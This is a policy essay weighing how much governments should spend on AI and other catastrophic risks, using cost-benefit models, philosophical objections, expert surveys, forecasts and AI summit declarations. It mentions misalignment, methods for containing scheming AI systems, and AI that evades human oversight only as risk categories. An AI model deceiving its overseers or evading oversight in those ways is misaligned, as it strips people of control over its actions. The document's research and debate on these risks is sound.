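In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year US programme against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters.

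| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | Under 400 billion dollars |
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a given American dies in such a catastrophe | At least 5/9 |
| US population | 330 million |
| Value of saving one life | 7 million dollars |
| Discount rate | 7% a year for ten years |

The 5/9 comes from 5 billion deaths in a world of under 9 billion people. Multiplying it by the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk gives a drop of about 0.055 points in each American's chance of dying, which saves 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

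Most of these inputs are cautious. The Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life was $11.8 million, and the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a large set of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

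Whether the bar is low depends on the initial risk. Estimates drawn mostly from Ord put the chance of a global catastrophe from the three sources at about 1.85% a decade, so the programme needs to remove only about an eighteenth of that risk. If the true risk were ten times lower and the programme removed the same share, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the programme would fail the test. The argument therefore depends on probabilities that experts dispute, though not on any view about future people.

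The paper's argument is also less relevant to AI than it might seem, because most of the roughly $320 billion in spending it lists is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The economist Charles Jones made a similar calculation for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values each life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. His baseline assumes that AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1%, that spending could reduce this to 0.5% at most, and that spending a full year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

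Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for these inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes, so the result is better evidence for spending something than for spending any particular amount.

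### Which case would voters accept?

Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not act on the full argument from future generations, because most citizens would vote it out. If the loss of those generations outweighed everything else, the government should keep paying for ever smaller cuts in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose isolated residents would be ready to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut spending that does little about existential risk, including Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts.

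Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it uses what citizens will pay to reduce their own risk of death. The programme would cost each American about $120 a year. Government agencies also know the method well, because presidents have required it for major regulations since the 1980s.

That argument is stronger for their programme than for cost-benefit analysis in general. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP comes to almost $7,000 per American a year, which voters would surely resist, although his calculation is also based on self-interest. Economists infer how much people value safety from the wages they accept for dangerous work, but people don't always vote to spend that much. They may also refuse to pay for protection against a disaster they don't expect to happen.

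Shulman and Thornley would account for concern about the future by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually for refuges to help survivors rebuild. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people evidently care about future generations when they think about them, but the researchers didn't ask what they would give up.

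Shulman and Thornley think the modest policy would sacrifice very little safety, because the best measures pass the cost-benefit test anyway and each one reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, the same research lowers the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

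### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bostrom's arithmetic multiplies a vast number of lives by a minute probability, which can lead to conclusions that almost nobody accepts, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose a government can either save 9,000 people from a flood for certain or fund a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. With 10^16 lives at stake, the project would save an expected 10,000 lives, so by this reasoning the government should fund it and let the 9,000 people drown.

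One reply is that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future with a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, and points out that hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If there is a limit, a small enough probability can't outweigh a certain and serious loss, however large the future is. But the lower the limit, the less a very long future adds, so a limit low enough to favor saving the flood victims would also weaken the case for putting extinction first.

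Another reply to the fanaticism objection is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. But the project also has to make the difference between survival and extinction. For one donor, the chance of that may well be one in many billions. Shulman and Thornley put it at 1 in 1,000 for a large government programme, and governments often act on smaller risks. The fanaticism objection is therefore serious against Bostrom's case for reducing risk by one millionth of a percentage point, but weak against a national safety programme.

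### Discounting future lives

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. Even a modest discount rate, if applied to lives, gives those in the distant future almost no weight. Bostrom assumes a population of a billion people who each live a century, which implies about 10 million births a year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a billion years of such births are worth about 330 million present lives, compared with 10^16 without discounting. Reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point, as in his example, would then be worth about three lives instead of 100 million.

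There are good reasons to discount money, which people can invest and which matters less to them as they grow richer. It's harder to justify discounting people just because they live later. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child cuts a foot on it. Most people would think this just as bad if it happened 100 years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the later injury would count for about a twentieth as much.

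A better reason to discount future lives is that humanity may be extinct by then. The economist Nicholas Stern allowed for this in his 2006 review of climate change with a rate of 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years, while at a tenth of that rate it would have a 37% chance. Someone who found the two rates equally plausible should put the chance at about 18%, which is what a single rate of about 0.017% a year would give. That is much closer to the lower rate than to Stern's.

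None of this does much damage to Shulman and Thornley's case, which looks only ten years ahead and already uses a 7% rate.

### Thorstad's model

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses the chance of later extinction to challenge the whole argument from future generations. He grants that future people count fully and that expected value is the right test. But he points out that many people who prioritize existential risk also think the risk is very high, and that if humanity faces high risk every century, it probably doesn't have a long future to protect.

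His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999v.

Now suppose a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged.

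1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, a gain of fr.
2. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus the expected value of all later centuries, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
3. The programme's value is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

If every century has value v and carries the same extinction risk r, surviving this century is worth v/r, so the gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than v.

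This greatly lowers Bostrom's estimate. He assumes a billion people living a century each, so v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% every century, survival is worth 5 billion lives, and cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. A tenth of v is still 100 million lives, so large cuts in risk remain very valuable. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable at present levels of spending, but he denies that it's so valuable that nothing else can compete.

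Several changes to the model matter less than one might expect. If the value of successive centuries rises in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth only 0.5v. If every century has the same value, but the government could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in this century and all future ones, the gain would be about 0.56v.

The result changes dramatically if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level, s, forever. The value of cutting this century's risk by f becomes:

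fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. With r at 20% and f at a tenth, the results are:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
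| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The argument from future generations therefore also has to assume that the danger will end soon and that the risk will then stay very low. Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for believing this are weak. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel between planets. Growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, but technology would keep advancing, and new technology is the main source of the risk. Hopes that humanity will become wiser are too vague to justify expecting the risk to fall a hundredfold or more.

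He leaves out the reason most relevant here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by helping people manage every other threat. This is possible, but it assumes that people first learn to control AI. Some versions also put a single authority in charge of everything, which many people would consider a catastrophe in itself.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objects that even a 0.01% existential risk per century is a strong assumption, because it makes survival for billions of years almost impossible. They add that engineers often cut failure rates by very large factors, for example in aircraft. That comparison is limited because aircraft designers learn from crashes, and no one would be left to learn from an extinction.

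Still, the future can be very valuable even if no one is sure that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the risk falls. A sceptic would have to put the chance of lasting safety well below 1 in 1,000 to bring the gain close to the simple model's 0.1v. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that safety is coming, but they don't seem strong enough to justify a probability that low.

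### People who will never exist

On what philosophers call person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who is never born isn't deprived of anything, so extinction is bad only because of what it does to people alive at the time. These views therefore exclude most of the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's calculation. They barely affect Shulman and Thornley's case, because the benefits it counts go mainly to people already alive.

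But the same views can also support taking large risks with AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, an earlier paper, Bostrom argued that for standard utilitarians, who count future people, safety matters much more than speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only existing people and reaches a very different result. He supposes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, then launching increases life expectancy whenever:

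(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, or below 33% if the gain were only 20 extra years. When Bostrom allows for safety research, waiting is often better than launching at once, but the best delay is usually only a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered.

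An average doesn't show how years of life are distributed among people. Under the same formula, killing 97% of people would be justified if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that total years of life are a poor guide to what a government may do to its citizens.

How much risk people should accept also depends on what they stand to gain. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considered AI that brings very fast growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount to people, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the limit falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain more from living longer than from buying more. But if AI also halves death rates, the limit in this second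 case rises to about 25%.

These results concern whether to build or delay advanced AI. They are not a reason to oppose funding for safety research, which raises the chance of getting AI's benefits.

### Duties to people harmed now

Another objection is that governments owe some things to particular people, even when a different policy would do more good overall. A worker whom a biased hiring system rejects has a complaint against the employer, and perhaps against a government that allowed it. A person who might live in 10,000 years has no comparable claim to be born. Thorstad notes that some people would consider it impermissible to move resources away from efforts against racial injustice or global poverty for the sake of the far future.

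Defenders of catastrophe prevention can answer that preventing catastrophe is also a matter of justice. If an AI company exposes 8 billion people to a risk of death without their consent, all of them have a complaint against it, including those who would gain nothing from its product. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens from being killed as well as from being cheated or discriminated against.

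That answer gives the government reason to address both kinds of harm, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money between them. Duties of justice seem decisive against a policy that would cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in extinction risk. They have much less force against Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about $40 billion a year, less than 1% of US federal spending. A government could pay for it and still meet its obligations to unemployed workers. Whether attention to extinction risk draws support away from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

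### Choosing between catastrophe and employment policy

A hypothetical choice shows how much these arguments differ. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion over a decade on either AI safety or insurance that tops up the wages of workers who lose their jobs to AI. The insurance would bring benefits worth $20 billion, or about 2,900 lives at $7 million each. The table shows the smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe that would make the safety spending the better choice under the assumptions above.

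| Argument | Cut in risk needed | What it implies for employment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations, with Bostrom's 10^16 lives | 1 in 3.5 trillion | Fund it only where it lowers existential risk |
| Thorstad's model, with a constant 20% risk per century | 1 in 1.8 million | Compare it with safety spending case by case |
| Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case | 1 in 32,000 | Fund both, as long as each is worth more than it costs |
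| Duties of justice | No figure | Pay what workers are owed first, then compare |

Shulman and Thornley's threshold is the hardest to meet because they count only American lives. The first $10 billion of safety spending still seems able to meet it, unless the risk from AI is very small or nobody knows how to reduce that risk. For the second or third $10 billion, wage insurance could easily be the better choice, because the most promising safety work would already have funding. Under maxipok, safety spending would remain the better choice until an extra $10 billion reduced the risk by less than 1 in 3.5 trillion, an effect too small for any government to measure.

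## Which AI risks do experts and forecasters rank highest?

The case for putting catastrophe first and the choice between safety spending and wage insurance both depend on how likely a catastrophe is. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so governments have to rely on informed judgement. Researchers have asked specialists to rate lists of risks, forecasters to put probabilities on defined disasters, and people who build AI to say what worries them. The results depend heavily on who answered and what they were asked.

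### A panel of 272 experts

The most detailed ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

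The list had 24 risks, and each expert rated only those on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The threshold for a catastrophe was the 1 million deaths or $100 billion given earlier, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

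| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts with relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power concentration | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Environmental harm | Above 12% | 12% | 34 |
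| Inequality and unemployment | Above 11% | 11% | 66 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon could fit either category. "Misalignment" means an AI system acts against human goals or values. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

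The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics. The high estimates overall are more striking than the order. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and no risk fell below 5% even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because catastrophes are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the combined chance. That calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 if 18 risks each had a 10% chance.

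They also ranked risks by average severity on the five-point scale, which gives a somewhat different order. False information came fifth, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while misalignment had a higher chance but fell outside the top five. Harms that are reliably bad rank higher by this measure. A risk certain to cause "severe" harm scores 4, while one with equal chances of being catastrophic or negligible scores 3, even if the catastrophe would be human extinction.

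The order changes again when experts could choose from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 to pick up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years:

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power concentration | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence campaigns | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

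If the experts had picked three risks at random, each would have received about 12.5%. The most popular choice got only about twice that. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score but wasn't among the top five concerns, while overreliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns and 20th by severity. The list has separate entries for disinformation campaigns, accidental falsehoods and the loss of shared reality, so experts worried about information in general had to split their votes.

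The experts agreed more about who should act. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This included responsibility for job loss, though not every expert agreed. One argued that chatbot makers don't have to look after displaced workers, just as solar panel manufacturers don't have to look after unemployed coal miners. The experts considered AI users and people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

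### Why unemployment stays above 10%

Experts estimate that, with pragmatic mitigations, inequality and unemployment have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment has a 9% chance. These figures don't show that experts now consider job loss the graver danger.

One reason for the result is that the experts expected mitigations to do more about misalignment, roughly halving its chance of catastrophe. One expert thought that methods for detecting and containing scheming AI systems could help, along with slower progress and rules requiring laboratories to adopt basic security. Another described inequality as deeply entrenched in economic and social systems, and thought AI would likely replace some workers while enriching its owners. This difference is plausible because a regulator can stop a company from releasing one dangerous model much more easily than it can stop thousands of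 employers from each replacing a few workers.

Still, a large drop doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start higher have further to fall and some mitigations may already be under way. They also described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a major expansion of unemployment insurance and another a small retraining scheme.

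The more important reason is that lost wages alone could reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe. One expert on the panel complained that a year out of work for 1 million software engineers would count as catastrophic even if the future was going well overall. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive. At the $10 million per life used earlier to compare the frameworks, a million deaths equals a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. The top category includes both of these losses as well as extinction.

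The wording made this worse, because the financial entry for "catastrophic" refers to economic collapse but starts at $100 billion, which the world economy produces in less than a day. Experts who relied on the description would have required a much larger loss than those who relied on the dollar figure.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. If one in a hundred misalignment catastrophes killed all 8 billion people, a 9% chance of catastrophe would include a 0.09% chance of extinction, for an expected loss of 7.2 million lives. If every unemployment catastrophe cost $10 trillion, an 11% chance of one would mean an expected loss of $1.1 trillion, equivalent to 110,000 lives valued at $10 million each. Misalignment would then be about 65 times worse, despite its lower probability. The comparison would change if unemployment also led to war or the collapse of governments, but the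 experts did not estimate how often it would.

The gap between 11% and 9% is also small for a survey of this size. Different groups of experts rated the two risks, and about twice as many rated misalignment, so the gap could easily reflect who happened to answer.

### Who answered, and what nobody asked

Anyone who met the entry requirements could nominate themselves for the Delphi panel, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to do so. Self-selection can have a very large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at about 50% beforehand. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Delphi panellists needed professional experience or published work on AI risk, which excludes casual enthusiasts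 but favours people who thought the risks important enough to build a career on. Each panellist then rated the risks in their own specialty, where Saeri and colleagues suspect that concern may be especially high.

The panel also doesn't represent world opinion well. Of the experts who reported a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. A panel with more experts from Africa might have ranked access to AI, or dependence on foreign companies, differently. The number of experts per risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, so the 12% for environmental harm is based on fairly few people.

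The experts judged how bad each risk was and who should address it, but nobody asked them which measures would work or what they would cost. This is the biggest omission for setting priorities.

### Other expert lists

Two international bodies asked similar questions in 2024, before the Delphi study. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI polled 348 experts from 68 countries for its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Of the experts, 78% were worried about damage to the reliability of information, 75% about states using AI in armed conflict, and 74% about inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power. The experts rated how concerned they were, not how likely or large each harm would be, and 18 months is too short to capture most routes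 to an existential catastrophe.

An OECD expert group published a list of ten priority risks the same year:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud
- races to deploy AI with too little investment in safety
- AI objectives that don't match human preferences and values
- power concentration in a few companies or countries
- accidents in critical systems
- surveillance and loss of privacy
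- institutions that can't keep up with the technology
- systems too opaque for anyone to hold their makers accountable
- worse inequality or poverty within or between countries

The list has no separate entry for job loss or extinction. Both could result from several of the listed risks, so the list is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for choosing which of the two to prioritize.

The World Internet Conference group, which sorts risks by urgency and consequence, gave a more recent view in November 2026, with far more Chinese participation. It judged crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems most pressing because they already cause substantial harm. It saw limited current harm from AI's effects on employment, education and people's thinking, but expected that harm to build up. It found little real-world exposure to catastrophic and existential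 risks so far, but potentially severe consequences.

That order partly reflects which harms get recorded. The group cites an OECD database of media reports on AI incidents and hazards, which has about 2,700 entries for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The media regularly report deepfake fraud, but they usually don't report that a graduate never got a first job, and they can't report an extinction that hasn't happened.

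### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the ambiguity in the Delphi study because their questions specify what has to happen and by when. The best-known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, it included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. They discussed the questions in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

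After months of discussion, experts on AI and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The typical expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction from AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This weakens the claim that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they are better forecasters. It doesn't show that the experts are right either, since skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to the next 75.

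For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk to examine it in depth. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far toward the other, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from one side having missed an argument that the other could simply explain.

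The newest forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of its regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as in the tournament, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

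| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe may be about how fast the technology will improve. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

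According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters and experts now give almost identical forecasts of the speed of AI progress. Both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 over the previous nine months, but superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Most members of both groups also expect AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, which shows that people can consider catastrophe a serious possibility and still be optimistic overall.

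Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. The two groups may still disagree about extinction, which requires much more to go wrong.

The Delphi results look high next to these forecasts. Experts on the institute's panel think that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of 1 million deaths and the same $100 billion. Some of the difference may come from slow or intangible harms, which counted in the Delphi study but wouldn't qualify as a single event. The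 rest suggests that the Delphi panel was more pessimistic, or less careful with probabilities, than people who forecast regularly.

If progress is rapid, the typical expert on the institute's panel sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, compared with a 5% chance of a mass-death catastrophe by 2050. This supports the high place of power concentration in the Delphi ranking.

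### What AI researchers worry about

People who develop AI know the technology well but don't usually study its risks, so surveys of them provide a check on panels of risk specialists. The two largest of these surveys seem to contradict each other.

In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has since polled a new sample of researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view in its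 title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Existential risk appears to be a minor concern among the 4,260 researchers whom O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Asked in an open question what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or poor judgement (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Asked about AI overall, 87% thought its benefits were at least as great as its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should spend less time speculating about future risks and more on harms that already concern the public.

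The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name fraud as the top worry, because fraud is happening now or because a 95% chance of avoiding extinction feels reassuring. Every researcher in the 2024 survey could have given extinction a 5% chance without changing the 3% figure. An expected-loss calculation would then rank extinction far above fraud, even though most of those researchers would still worry more about fraud.

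The ranking also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4%) separately from existential risk. Together the two categories come to about 7%, the same as jobs, though some respondents who worry about control may not have extinction in mind. Inequality (3.8%) was also counted separately from jobs. No category reached 11%, so the survey doesn't show that researchers agree on some other priority.

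Each survey has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

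In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace responds to the worry that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is good evidence against self-selection as the explanation, but weaker evidence that the 5% is accurate, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same number as everyone else. Grace regards the answers as rough estimates, useful mainly for showing that many AI researchers don't assume that AI is safe.

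Grace is also right that the 2023 survey had a higher response rate, at about 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their own survey, but that counts everyone who opened it. The 4,260 people in their final results are about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

### What expert rankings can settle

These studies found serious concern about AI catastrophe among risk specialists, professional forecasters and ordinary AI researchers, not just a fringe. Experts also see catastrophe and social harm as compatible concerns. Power concentration ranks near the top of the Delphi study alongside weapons, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 worried about both extinction and inequality.

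They don't settle how much to spend. Under Shulman and Thornley's method, in the earlier choice between $10 billion for AI safety and $10 billion for wage insurance, safety was the better choice if it cut the chance of catastrophe over a decade by at least 1 in 32,000. If the risks estimated in the adversarial collaboration are spread evenly over the rest of the century, the safety spending would have to remove only about 0.1% of the decade's risk on the concerned group's estimate of 20%, but about a fifth on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. A $10 billion safety programme might well remove 0.1% of the risk, but removing a fifth would be a remarkable success. None of the panels estimated what share of the risk that much money could remove.

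## What do governments put first in talks and laws on AI?

Governments have to set priorities even though experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Which concern they put first depends largely on the kind of document. In the declarations from AI summits, catastrophe was the most urgent concern in 2023 but was absent by 2025, while access to AI and economic development became higher priorities. Laws on the developers of frontier AI put catastrophe first and hardly mention unemployment.

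### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. The declaration doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential".

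The signatories called fairness, privacy, accountability and several other matters "critically important", but they used "especially urgent" only for understanding and acting on the risks of frontier AI. They mentioned employment only as one of the areas of daily life, like housing and transport, where people already use AI and it poses risks. On access, they welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own capacity. The United States and China both joined, which did not happen again until 2026.

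At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the hosts listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one text, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed another the next day. Despite this broader focus, the ministers gave examples of "severe risks" that were more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. According to Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit*, these included AI that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that the countries would work together on thresholds for such risks. Sixteen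 companies also promised to publish the point at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

China signed neither the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) nor the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by "The World and Japan" Database. It isn't among the leaders named in the first or the ministers named in the second.

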